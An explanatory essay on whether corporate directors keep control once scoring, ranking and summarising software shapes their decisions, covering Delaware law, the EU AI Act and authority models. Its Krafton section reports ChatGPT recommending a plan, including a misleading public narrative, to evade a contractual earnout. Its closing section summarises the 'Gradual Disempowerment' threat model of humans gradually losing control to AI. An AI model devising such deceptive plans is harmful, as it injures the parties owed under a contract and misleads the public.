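# Algorithmic systems in corporate board decisions, and how much control directors keep

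## What boards decide and where software enters

A board of directors is legally responsible for directing a company. Most directors work part-time and decide a small number of large matters, while salaried managers run the business. A good deal of software now sits between the business and the board. Some programs score the risk of a loan or pick out suspicious payments for a compliance officer to read. Others rank investment proposals or draft the papers that directors read before a meeting. Investors also use software of their own to decide how to vote their shares. All of these are algorithmic systems, meaning software that scores, ranks, selects or recommends, whether it uses fixed rules, a statistical model or artificial intelligence (AI). People disagree about who controls a company's decisions once such systems are in place: the directors who approve the decisions, the software, or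 the people who chose the software and set it up.

### What a board does and what it leaves to others

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the main international principles of corporate governance. Under these principles, a board guides strategy, reviews budgets and oversees large investments and acquisitions. It sets the company's risk appetite, meaning how much risk the company will accept. It hires the chief executive and replaces them if necessary. It also ensures that the accounts and internal controls are sound. Management handles nearly everything else. For example, a bank's board decides how much the bank may lend to hotels overall and what losses it is prepared to bear, while management normally approves each loan.

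Some countries have two boards, a supervisory board of non-executive directors above a management board of executives, while others seat both groups on a single board. In both systems, committees do much of the detailed work on audit, pay and risk, but the OECD's position is that the whole board remains responsible for what it decides on their advice, unless the law provides otherwise.

Directors have little time for this work. Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026) found in *Board Overload* that boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, averaged 10.8 members and 7.7 meetings in 2024, almost the same as a decade earlier, although regulators and investors had added many subjects to their agendas. One director told them that, with ten issues to consider, he or she would pick the top three, and the other seven would be discussed on the sidelines of the meeting or not at all.

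### How information reaches the board

Directors learn about the company mostly from the people they supervise. Business units record what they sell, lend and lose. Risk and compliance staff turn those records into reports on risks and possible breaches of the law. Executives decide which reports matter and what to propose. The corporate secretary, who organises board business, then assembles the agenda and the "board pack" of papers. The OECD notes that non-executive directors typically do not have the same access to information as key managers.

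Board packs are long. Shapira and colleagues cite a study which estimated that a director of a large company gets about 600 pages and spends three to four hours reading them, or roughly twenty seconds a page. The study is by Board Intelligence, which sells software for preparing board papers and so has an interest in finding that packs are bad. Law Debenture, a British governance services firm, reports a lower average of 220 pages in 2025, up 27% since 2019, from research covering 1,676 organisations. Banks' packs are probably longer. *Information Overload* (2019), a report by the English accountancy institute ICAEW, found that packs in financial services often passed a thousand pages. In Board Intelligence's 2024 survey, 57% of directors had trouble recognising the key messages in their papers, and 42% thought management was not upfront enough about bad news.

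Someone has to condense the material for the board, and that person also selects what directors see. *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (Morrison, 2026) summarises surveys and interviews by the Society for Corporate Governance, a US association of corporate secretaries and similar staff. One secretary said that nothing got onto the agenda unless the secretary put it there. Another required a summary of one or two pages on most topics. Only 10% of the organisations surveyed used AI to prepare, distribute or document board materials and meetings, but 46% were exploring, testing or planning it. Drafting such summaries was among the common uses. Filtering, meaning the selection of which cases, options or facts reach the person who decides, is therefore much older than AI, but software adds more filters, many of them at levels of the company far below the board.

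### One loan portfolio on its way to the boardroom

A hypothetical bank has 4,000 loans to small hotels and restaurants, averaging $300,000 each, for a total portfolio of $1.2 billion. The table covers the portfolio from the first loan application to the board meeting where directors vote on expanding it.

| Step | What the software does | What the next person does not see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan application | Scores each applicant's chance of default within a year. A rule approves those under 2%, rejects those over 6% and sends the rest to a loan officer | Rejected applicants who would have repaid |
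| Payment screening | Selects borrowers' payments that resemble money laundering | Payments that fell just short of a warning |
| Monthly review | Rescores all 4,000 loans and selects the 60 worst for the risk staff | The other 3,940 |
| Loss estimate | Combines the scores into one expected loss for the portfolio | How far off the figure could be |
| Capital planning | Ranks nine lines of business by return and recommends 20% more hotel lending | Uses of the money that nobody entered |
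| Risk report | Summarises forty pages in one | That a third of the hotels stand on the same stretch of coast |
| Board pack | Summarises the pack for a director and suggests questions | Whatever the page above had already lost |

Banks estimate the expected loss by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose on a default, and the amount outstanding. With a 3% probability and a 40% loss, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.40 × $1.2 billion, or $14.4 million a year. If the board has set a limit of $20 million, the paper reports the portfolio as within appetite. But if the model was trained on data from years when the hotels were full, and the true probability is 5%, the expected loss is $24 million and the bank is over its limit, although the one-page summary would still show the portfolio as within appetite.

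The list has about 60 loans because that is how many the risk staff can review in a month. Someone set the threshold, the score above which the system raises a warning, to produce a list of that length. A staffing decision therefore determines which risks anyone at the bank looks at, and that decision seems very unlikely to come before the board.

At the meeting, the directors spend ten minutes on the item and approve another $240 million of hotel lending. Nobody has behaved improperly, and given the page in front of them, the directors would have struggled to explain a refusal.

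### Rules, models, language models and agents

The systems in the table work in different ways, and a person who wants to check one has to know which kind it is.

A fixed rule, such as rejecting every applicant over 6%, is the easiest to check. Anyone who can read the rule can predict its result, and an auditor who reruns last year's cases will get the same answers. The rerun does not show whether 6% is a sensible threshold.

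A statistical model estimates something unknown from past data. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Under the guidance, reviewers examine whether a model's design and data make sense, compare its output with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. For the hotel loans, the comparison means checking whether about three in a hundred of the loans that scored 3% defaulted. This test is useful but slow, because a one-year forecast takes a year to check and nobody can see how the model performs in a slump until one happens. When the bank has bought the model, the vendor may also withhold the code,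 data or method. The regulators say the bank should still study the design as far as it can and test the results.

Text generated by a language model is harder to check because there is no measure, such as a default rate, to compare it with. To check a summary, someone has to read the original forty pages and look for what is missing. The summary was supposed to save that work, so in practice a company can check only a sample. The same request may also produce a different summary the next day, and the supplier may update the model in the meantime. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of their guidance because they considered the technology too new and changing too fast.

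An agent is software that takes actions, such as blocking a payment or moving money. Checking it means finding out what it has permission to do, what it has done, and whether anyone can stop it in time. These matter more than how sophisticated it is. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, tells its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. (Following a recent executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence".) Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two forms of human supervision. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a "human on the loop", the system proceeds while being monitored by a person who has the authority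 and practical ability to step in.

A single step often combines several kinds of software. In the first row of the table, a rule applies a cut-off to a model's score, and a bank can test the score thoroughly without anyone asking who chose the cut-off.

### Formal and real authority

The invented board had the legal right to refuse the extra lending, but it may not have controlled the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Its opening example is a chain much like the one above, in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

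Rubber-stamping can be a reasonable choice. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but one who knows far less than the subordinate and broadly shares the subordinate's aims may do better to accept it than to guess. Real authority can therefore pass to subordinates without any change in the law or the organisation chart. Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates, who have interests of their own, such as perks and career prospects. The executive who chose a piece of software's settings has such interests too, even though the software does not.

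### Votes that directors do not cast

Shareholders hold formal authority over a few matters. Aghion and Tirole list the election of directors, mergers, changes to the corporate charter and decisions in which directors have a conflict of interest. Directors can only recommend how to vote on these. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies can hardly study every ballot, so many funds buy recommendations from a proxy adviser, a firm that researches ballots and advises investors how to vote. Some also use automatic vote submission, often called robo-voting, which submits votes as recommended without a person reviewing each ballot.

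The company owns none of this software, but it still narrows what the board can do. Directors who lose enough votes may lose their seats, so they have reason to learn the voters' criteria in advance. Shapira and colleagues report that several groups of investors vote against directors who pay too little attention to matters such as greenhouse gas emissions. When they asked why boards had not grown along with their workload, practitioners pointed to investors and proxy advisers, who are suspicious of boards of unusual size. A board that wants three more members to share the reading may therefore drop the idea before any vote. If votes automatically follow a preset policy, the board also has fewer people it could persuade.

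### Five tests of control

Real authority does not appear in the minutes, so one has to look for it indirectly. Five questions help.

1. Who sets the criteria? Somebody chose the 6% cut-off, the 60-name list and the measure of return that favoured hotels. A board that approved those settings, and understood what they would do, has some control even over cases it never sees. If they are the vendor's defaults, it has much less.

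2. Who can see what the system left out? The risk staff could draw a random sample from the 3,940 loans that raised no warning. A director with a one-page summary cannot, unless she knows that the longer report exists and asks for it.

3. How often do people override the system, that is, decide against its recommendation? The rate is easy to misread. A credit committee that overrides 2% of recommendations may have an excellent system, or it may have stopped reading. To tell which, one needs to know how often the system was wrong and whether the overrides fell on those cases. Overreliance is the name for accepting an output when the available information should have led the person to reject it.

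4. Who can replace the system? A board can order management to change supplier, at a price that rises with every process built around the old one. It cannot replace the software that its shareholders use to vote.

5. Who answers for the result? Directors have legal duties to inform themselves and to oversee the company, a manager may lose a job, and a vendor's liability depends largely on its contract. A director can come out badly on the first four questions and still have to answer for the loss.

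### Who is said to be in control

The most traditional view is that directors remain in control, because the decision is legally theirs and they may question or reject whatever a system produces. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, expects AI to strengthen directors by narrowing the gap between what management knows and what the board can find out. Spasevski and Drpljanin, in *Corporate Governance at the Edge of the Machine*, hold that software becomes a "governing actor" when people defer to it, when it shapes the options they see and when nobody can meaningfully challenge its reasoning. Others place control with the people who choose and configure the software, whether executives, vendors or proxy advisers. Some would deliberately give AI a larger share of board decisions, arguing that it could make some of them better than part-time directors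 can.

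## The case that directors remain in control

Directors have always relied on other people's work. They approve a merger based on a banker's valuation, or a lending limit based on figures from the risk staff, and are still considered to be in control of the company. On the traditional view, an algorithmic system is one more source of advice. Directors who approve its recommendation without asking any questions have still made a decision, and they are responsible for the result. The software cannot be, because it holds no office and owes no duties.

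The argument so far concerns formal authority, which few people dispute. The stronger version holds that directors keep real authority too. They may take advice from almost anyone, but they may not hand over the decision, and a court may later examine how they reached it. Directors who know this have a reason to question a system's output before they vote, and a board that questions its advice properly has a good deal of effective control. The strength of this argument depends on what the law requires of directors.

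### What Delaware law requires

Much of the case law comes from Delaware, the US state where most large American companies are incorporated. According to *AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026), about 68% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, were incorporated there in 2022.

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors either manage the company's business themselves or direct the people who do. A bank's board can therefore leave decisions on individual loans to managers, who can leave them to a scoring model. Directors must be human beings, so software cannot serve as one. According to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a legal guide, a company may alter its directors' duties only where a Delaware statute permits it, and the statutes permit little. A board that resolved to follow a model's capital plan every year would still owe the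 same duties with each new plan.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which means they hold their power for the benefit of the company and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves, before deciding, of the important information reasonably available.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had been grossly negligent in approving a sale of the company, even though the price of $55 a share was far above the market price. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had negotiated the sale and described it to the board in about twenty minutes. The directors approved it at a two-hour meeting, with no valuation study and without having read the merger agreement. They argued that they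 had relied on Van Gorkom's report, but he knew little about the basis for the price himself, and a few questions would have revealed this. A board is in much the same position when a manager presents an AI-written summary without having read the documents behind it.

Few directors lose such cases, because of the business judgment rule. Delaware judges presume that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest. Unless the shareholder who sues rebuts that presumption, the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. In 1986, the year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware added a second protection, section 102(b)(7), which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have such a clause. A director who carelessly approves a bad recommendation, whether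 from a person or a program, will therefore usually pay no damages.

### Whether software output counts as advice

Section 141(e) gives directors a further defence. A director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records, or on information and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on "any other person" if the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

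Software does not fit this wording well. Mojica points out that an AI system is not an officer, an employee or a committee, nor is it an expert who can bear responsibility or explain the limits of a method. She writes that in every case so far that invoked the section, people had gathered and produced the information. A legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that a board has to rely on the people who use and validate the AI, because reliance on the output alone is not protected.

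That is probably enough for most of what reaches a board. Suppose the invented bank's chief risk officer presents the $14.4 million loss estimate for the hotel loans. The estimate came from a model, but an officer is reporting it, and directors may rely on that report in good faith. Mojica asks whether directors are still protected when the human expert has relied on AI, and no court has settled the point. It would be odd if they lost all protection, since officers have based reports on statistical models for decades. A judge would more likely ask whether the officer had checked the model and whether the directors had any reason for doubt. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) likewise distinguishes good-faith reliance on competent experts, which Delaware law protects, from blind reliance, which it does not.

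One might also argue that software output is a company record, since the statute does not require a person to present the records. This argument seems sound for a list of loan balances but much weaker for a forecast.

The gap is widest at the last step, where a director pastes the board pack into a chatbot at home and reads only the summary. The director loses one defence because no officer has presented that summary or vouched for it, but only that one. A shareholder would still have to overcome the business judgment rule, and the charter clause would probably rule out damages.

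### The duty to watch for trouble

Much of a company's software does work that the board has made no decision about, such as screening payments. Directors have an oversight duty here, which Delaware's Court of Chancery set out in the *Caremark* case of 1996. Caremark was a health care company that had pleaded guilty to a felony over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The court wrote that directors could be liable for such misconduct by employees only if there was a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system.

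The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions and paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. The bank had a reporting programme, so its directors were not liable even though the programme had failed. Because the court treated the breach as bad faith, a charter clause cannot protect directors from liability for it, but that treatment also makes the breach very hard for shareholders to prove.

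*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made directors' duty of oversight more demanding. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholder's complaint, tests had found contamination for years and managers knew of it, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report such findings to the board. The company answered that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor, as a board, the risks most central to the business.

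A company may have excellent software that sends every warning to a compliance officer, but if all the warnings about a central risk are filtered out before they reach the directors, the board has much the same problem as Blue Bell's. *Marchand* does not set a standard for how good the software must be. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog's reading of the law, directors need not understand the inner workings of a machine-learning model, but they must make a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise a system with its limits in mind.

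Mojica shows how little the oversight duty may require. She imagines that Caremark's board had installed an AI system that detected only 40% of the illegal payments. The directors would probably escape liability because they had a system and had not ignored it, though prosecutors deciding whether to charge the company may expect more. A 40% detection rate is hard to judge without knowing how many payments human reviewers would have caught, but a board can satisfy the oversight duty without asking. Such a board would do badly on the previous section's tests of control because it does not know what its system misses.

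### Owning a decision that rests on an opaque system

Some legal scholars think that a board abdicates when it uses a "black box", a system whose route from data to output nobody can explain. They compare it to consulting an oracle. Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, disagrees, and hers is the most careful defence of the traditional view. She argues that a board abdicates when it gives up its discretion by committing itself to follow a system's recommendation whatever it is, however explainable the system. A board can use an opaque system without abdicating if it treats the recommendation as one element in a wider judgment. Few directors could explain how a search engine ranks its results, yet nobody thinks that a board abdicates by searching the web.

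Langenbucher's main example is a drug company whose board is considering research based on predictions from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. The directors need to know how reliable the predictions are, what it costs to test them and what the company stands to lose if they are wrong. An explanation of how AlphaFold reached them would be of little use. Langenbucher calls the uncertainty about the predictions a known unknown. Boards constantly deal with known unknowns, such as how customers will react to the closure of bank branches, and judges generally leave the guess to them.

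Langenbucher argues, however, that a board has no discretion to gamble on breaking the law. Suppose a bank's board installs a black-box model to decide on consumer loans. The bank has programmed the model to ignore sex and ethnicity, but first names can stand in for both, and neither the directors nor the engineers can tell which variables the model uses. On this view, the directors cannot treat the risk of discrimination as one more known unknown to weigh against the expected profit. If a court reads the discrimination statute as requiring only that the model ignore protected characteristics, the board may use the model. On a stricter reading, the board may have to do without it.

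She combines these points in a matrix with two dimensions. "Trust" is the discretion courts allow a board on a given subject, which is wide for business strategy and narrow for compliance and risk management. "Ownership" is the extent to which the board reached the decision itself rather than taking it from others.

| | High ownership | Low ownership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wide discretion** | Low scrutiny: a research investment prompted by AlphaFold's predictions | Medium scrutiny: a business strategy that rests mainly on an AI forecast |
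| **Narrow discretion** | Medium scrutiny: lending with a model that can explain each decision | Enhanced scrutiny: automated lending by a black-box model |

One decision can fall into several cells at once. The invented bank's plan to lend hotels another $240 million is a business judgment that relies heavily on a model, so it would receive medium scrutiny. If the 6% cut-off turned out to exclude applicants of one ethnic group, that part of the decision would receive much more.

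The matrix is a proposal for judges, and no court has adopted it. Langenbucher also uses "ownership" in two senses, first for how much outside help the board took and then for whether it can find out the reasons for a model's output. The explainable lending model scores high on ownership because the bank can find out why one applicant was preferred to another, even though the model does as much of the work as the black box. A board might understand a model thoroughly and still let it decide everything, which would be high ownership in the second sense but low in the first. In Delaware, stricter scrutiny of compliance also does not make directors likely to pay damages, because a shareholder who sues over failed oversight has to prove bad faith.

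A bigger limit is that the argument works only if directors can judge how likely the AI is to be wrong. It suits AlphaFold's predictions well, since a laboratory can test them. The hotel bank's directors could not weigh the risk of error in their loss estimate, so by Langenbucher's own standard they did not own that part of the decision. She confines her paper to AI that makes predictions, and the defence does not obviously extend to AI that writes the board's papers, where errors are harder to measure.

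German law requires executives who rely on expert advice to check for themselves whether it is plausible, given what they know of the business. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice heard a case about executives who had carried out an unlawful capital increase on the advice of a law firm, one of whose partners sat on their supervisory board. The court rejected their defence that they had relied on the firm, because they should have made this check. Delaware's statute puts more weight on how the board chose its expert. For software, the German test seems the better safeguard, since a director who knows the coast might notice that a third of the hotels stand on it, even if the bank chose its vendor carefully.

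### The EU AI Act and the reason for deference

European legislation raises a different doubt about the traditional view. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates companies that build or use AI systems. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring or consumer credit. These duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

Montagnani and Passador (2026) acknowledge in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that the Act does not regulate boards. It affects directors indirectly, because they authorise and supervise systems that the company may use only if the systems meet these requirements. Montagnani and Passador focus more on how the Act affects the business judgment rule. They argue that judges defer to directors, even when their decisions are bad, on the assumption that the decisions are mainly the directors' own.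 If an opaque system has shaped the options and the directors cannot meaningfully question it, that assumption becomes doubtful, and so does the reason for deferring. They do not want to abolish the rule or create new duties. They think deference remains justified where software informs human judgment, but that the rule would end up protecting abdication where software replaces that judgment.

Montagnani and Passador also worry that the Act will make things worse in one respect, because a company can produce the required logs, assessments and sign-offs without anyone having thought hard about the system. They borrow the auditing scholar Michael Power's phrase for such exercises, "rituals of verification". A judge who saw a thick file might wrongly conclude that the board had exercised judgment.

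The Act's duties take effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. A company therefore has to check the current dates before treating those duties as binding. Montagnani and Passador say the argument about deference does not depend on the Act lasting or on regulators enforcing it, because directors everywhere increasingly rely on systems they do not fully understand.

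Langenbucher agrees with Montagnani and Passador that a board may use AI but may not let it decide. They differ on what a director has to understand. For Langenbucher, it can be enough to understand how likely a prediction is to be wrong and what the consequences of an error would be. Montagnani and Passador put more weight on whether directors can question the system itself. Langenbucher's position is more convincing for a forecast with a track record, but theirs is more convincing where the system chooses which options the directors see, because an error rate for those options gives no information about the ones the system left out.

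### Fortis Advisors v. Krafton

In March 2026 a Delaware court described how a chief executive had used a chatbot to plan a corporate takeover. Krafton, a South Korean video game company, had bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised an "earnout", a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so the payment would reach its maximum at revenue of about $150 million. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including when to launch games, and Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct.

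In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) describes what happened as a studio that Krafton had bought prepared to release *Subnautica 2*. In May 2025 Krafton's finance staff projected an earnout of $191.8 million in their base case and $242.2 million in their best case. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought he had overpaid for the studio and feared looking like a "pushover". On 2 June Maria Park, his head of corporate development, warned him that dismissing the studio's executives, even with cause, would probably not cancel the earnout and might lead to a lawsuit and damage Krafton's reputation.

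Kim then consulted ChatGPT. Its first answer, like Park's, was unwelcome because it described the earnout as difficult to cancel. He persisted and, at the chatbot's suggestion, formed a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a cheaper deal or take over the studio. If no deal was possible, ChatGPT recommended presenting the dispute to fans as a matter of quality, locking down the studio's publishing rights on the game store Steam, and preparing material for a legal defence.

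Will found that over the next month Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations". Krafton falsely told fans in a post that the founders were considering an invitation to return to the game. It locked the studio out of Steam, and its lawyers began building a file. On 1 July it dismissed all three executives and replaced them on the studio's board. The new board resolved that the game would not go on early release without a majority vote of the directors.

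The court held that Krafton had broken the contract. Will reinstated Gill with full operational control, ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam and extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of his absence. She also declared the board's resolution ineffective to the extent that it interfered with his control over the launch. The board's human directors had the legal power to pass it, but she would not allow a parent company to use a subsidiary's board to evade its promises.

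Before the end of March, Gill's side wrote to Will that Krafton had defied her ruling by announcing the launch without Gill, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO says publisher Krafton ‘self-servingly’ chose its release*. The game came out in May and sold more than four million copies. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026) reported at the start of July that the parties had settled. Krafton would pay bonuses to all the studio's staff, Gill would leave, and both sides would drop the proceedings, so the second phase of the case, on damages, never produced a ruling.

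The case lends some support to the traditional view. Nobody treated the chatbot as the author of the plan. Kim chose the goal, the company carried out the steps, and the court held the company responsible. The chats mattered as evidence of motive, and Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some of them. It is also unclear how much difference the software made, since a large company with a legal department could have thought of locking the Steam account without it.

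But this was a contract ruling about a chief executive's conduct. The court did not decide whether a board may rely on AI, and nobody had asked it to. The studio's former owners did not need to show that Kim had consulted the chatbot carelessly, and proof that he had been careful would not have won the case for Krafton. In *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, three lawyers at Mayer Brown, likewise find no new legal standard for the use of AI in the opinion. They mostly advise other companies about evidence, warning that a court may read what an executive types into a chatbot.

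### Liability afterwards and control beforehand

All of this law concerns who is responsible for a decision, which is different from who controlled it. The owner of a lorry may have to pay for a crash that an employee caused while the owner was asleep. Similarly, a court could hold directors responsible for a loss that resulted from a threshold that somebody else chose and the directors had never heard of.

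Defenders of the traditional view reply that people act differently when they expect to answer for the result. A lorry owner who is liable for accidents has a reason to hire careful drivers and check the brakes. Similarly, a director who has read about *Marchand* has a reason to ask which central risks the company's software monitors and how its warnings reach the board. On this view, directors exercise control by asking such questions in advance, and a lawsuit only has to be likely enough to prompt them to do so.

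This is a plausible description of directors' incentives, but Delaware law has weakened them considerably. Charter clauses remove damages for carelessness, oversight claims require proof of bad faith, and company insurance often pays when directors settle. Directors may still fear damage to their reputations or months of depositions. How much these fears change how boards handle software is an empirical question, and the legal writers discussed here argue mainly from doctrine.

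Krafton is only one case, but it is discouraging, because Kim went ahead despite a written warning about a lawsuit. The expectation of liability may even have encouraged him, since he told a colleague that a director who was a "pushover" would breach fiduciary duty. However, Kim was a chief executive defending his own deal. A part-time director with nothing to gain from the plan might well have listened to Park.

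Fear of liability can also lead directors to produce paperwork instead of exercising judgment. *Operational AI Washing*, a series by the law firm Akerman on AI and directors' liability, describes the board's records as the main evidence both for shareholders who sue and for the company's defense. Directors who accept this will make sure the minutes record a discussion of the model. At the invented bank, such a discussion would have helped only if somebody had asked how far off the $14.4 million figure might be. A director worried about a lawsuit might have asked that, because the figure was on the page, but would probably not have asked about the coastline, because nothing in the summary suggested that it mattered.

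## The case that control has moved to software or to those who configure it

The directors of the invented bank approved the hotel lending without learning that a third of the hotels stood on one stretch of coast. The law treats the decision as theirs. Some critics would say that the software made it, since the ranking and the summary left the directors little to decide. Others would say that the bank's managers made it, because they bought the software, chose its settings and knew which results would suit them. If the software controls such decisions, the board should have it tested and explained. But if managers control them through the software, even thorough testing could miss the problem, which is who chose the settings and why.

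### Software as a governing actor

Spasevski and Drpljanin, two legal scholars in North Macedonia, distinguish technical instruments from governing actors. A spreadsheet is an instrument, because the person using it weighs the information and picks the outcome. A governing actor influences the company's decisions and produces legal or economic consequences, and the people who formally hold authority rely on it. Boards, senior managers and auditors all qualify. On this account, software joins them under four conditions:

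1. The people who formally decide defer to its outputs.
2. It structures which options they can see or will regard as acceptable.
3. Its outputs have direct consequences for the company, such as a blocked payment or an automatically submitted vote.
4. Nobody can meaningfully challenge or reconstruct its reasoning.

Spasevski and Drpljanin claim that directors still meet and sign decisions, but that the judgment behind those decisions comes from software. They do not suggest that software is a legal person or has intentions.

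The hotel bank meets three of the four conditions. Its scoring rule approves some applicants before anyone looks at them, its capital plan leaves out uses of the money that nobody entered, and its directors deferred to the result. But the 6% cut-off fails the fourth condition, since anyone at the bank could read it and object. That cut-off may well steer more money than any opaque part of the system. Being able to question a rule makes little difference if nobody thinks to do so, so the fourth condition seems too strict. A finance director whom the board has trusted for years would also meet the other three.

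The evidence for this account is thin. Spasevski and Drpljanin's main example is a bank whose board adopts an automated model to classify loans and stops questioning it because its track record is good. After a market shock, a cluster of "low risk" loans defaults, and the board cannot explain how the model weighed its variables. They call the example "hypothetical but plausible", so it cannot show how often boards behave this way. They also point to Aladdin, a platform run by the asset manager BlackRock, which by their figures supports investment decisions on more than $21 trillion of assets. Wide use does not establish that the platform controls those decisions, because two fund managers could read the same risk report on it and make opposite trades.

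### Why a board approves what it has not studied

Economic theory gives this account better support. Aghion and Tirole distinguish between formal and real authority using a mathematical model of a superior and a subordinate, such as a board and its management. The model needs only a few changes to put an algorithmic system in the subordinate's place.

In the model, several possible projects look identical until somebody studies them. At least one would be a disaster, so nobody wants to pick at random. The board learns which project is best for it with probability E, and the subordinate learns which is best for itself with probability e. If the board knows its best project, it chooses that one. Otherwise it approves the subordinate's proposal, if there is one. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

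Suppose a board has informed itself independently on 20% of the matters before it, and the system has the data to make a sound proposal on 90%.

| Has the board studied the matter? | Does the system have a sound proposal? | Share of matters | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Either | 20% | The board makes its own choice |
| No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | The board approves the proposal |
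| No | No | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | Nothing goes ahead |

The board could reject any proposal, yet the system's proposals settle 72% of matters.

This can benefit the company. Suppose the board's own favourite project is worth B, and the proposed one gives the company, on average, a fraction α of that value. Before subtracting the cost of the directors' time, the board's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If B is $10 million and α is 0.7, a board working alone earns an average of $2 million per matter, because it acts on only a fifth of matters. With the system, it earns an average of $7.04 million.

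The directors' control is likely to shrink further because the system makes their own study less valuable. On the same figures, studying a matter without the system is worth $10 million to the company, since otherwise nothing happens. With the system, the company can expect $6.3 million from approving whatever it proposes, so studying the matter adds only $3.7 million. For this reason, a superior in Aghion and Tirole's model investigates less when the subordinate is better informed and when their interests are closer. If the directors studied 10% of matters instead of 20%, the system's proposals would settle 81% of all matters. Overload and urgency also weaken directors' control. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when they receive the annual report usually have to approve it.

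The 72% depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the board prefers an unstudied proposal to doing nothing. If the directors expected the average proposal to lose money, they should reject everything they had not studied, and the system would decide nothing. Aghion and Tirole also consider an intermediate case, in which one of the possible projects would lose money. A board that knows this can withhold approval until it sees evidence ruling that project out. The hotel bank's directors could have refused to vote until someone showed them how much the bank would lose if the hotels stood empty for a year. This works only if the board, or someone it trusts, can check the evidence, so Spasevski and Drpljanin's worry about reasoning that nobody can challenge matters most here.

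The model also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it, because a random project might hurt him too. This fits people better than software. Scoring software has no stake in the outcome and produces a score for every loan, including loans unlike any in its data. If directors cannot tell which scores are for such loans, they may approve every proposal on the 80% of matters they have not studied, and one in ten of those proposals will have no sound basis.

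The calculation also treats the board's knowledge and the system's data as unrelated, though this affects the result less than one might expect. If the system had a sound proposal on every matter the directors had studied, its proposals would settle 70% of matters. If the directors had studied every matter on which the system had no sound proposal, the figure would be 80%.

Human subordinates work less hard when they expect a superior to overrule them, so a superior may gain from being too busy to interfere. Software does not lose motivation, but the analysts who work with it might. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses a superior who can give a decision either to a person or to an AI whose choices match the superior's aims more closely. When the superior needs the person to keep learning about the options, the superior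 can do better by leaving the decision with that person, and even by investing less in making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger as people falling asleep at the wheel. A board that buys a more accurate system could therefore have fewer managers able to explain when it is wrong.

### Pressure from competitors

A board that responds to all this by studying more matters itself may put its company at a competitive disadvantage, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their broader concern is that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. In companies, they expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that insists on strict human oversight would then be slower and more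 expensive to run than its rivals, perhaps too much so to survive.

Control can move from directors to software even if no AI seeks power. Each system may do exactly what its company specified, and each board may have a sensible reason for delegating a little more. Companies that expect to automate a task also have less reason to train people in it, so in time fewer people can check the work. A law requiring human oversight might slow the process, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to have strong reasons to get around it if oversight is expensive.

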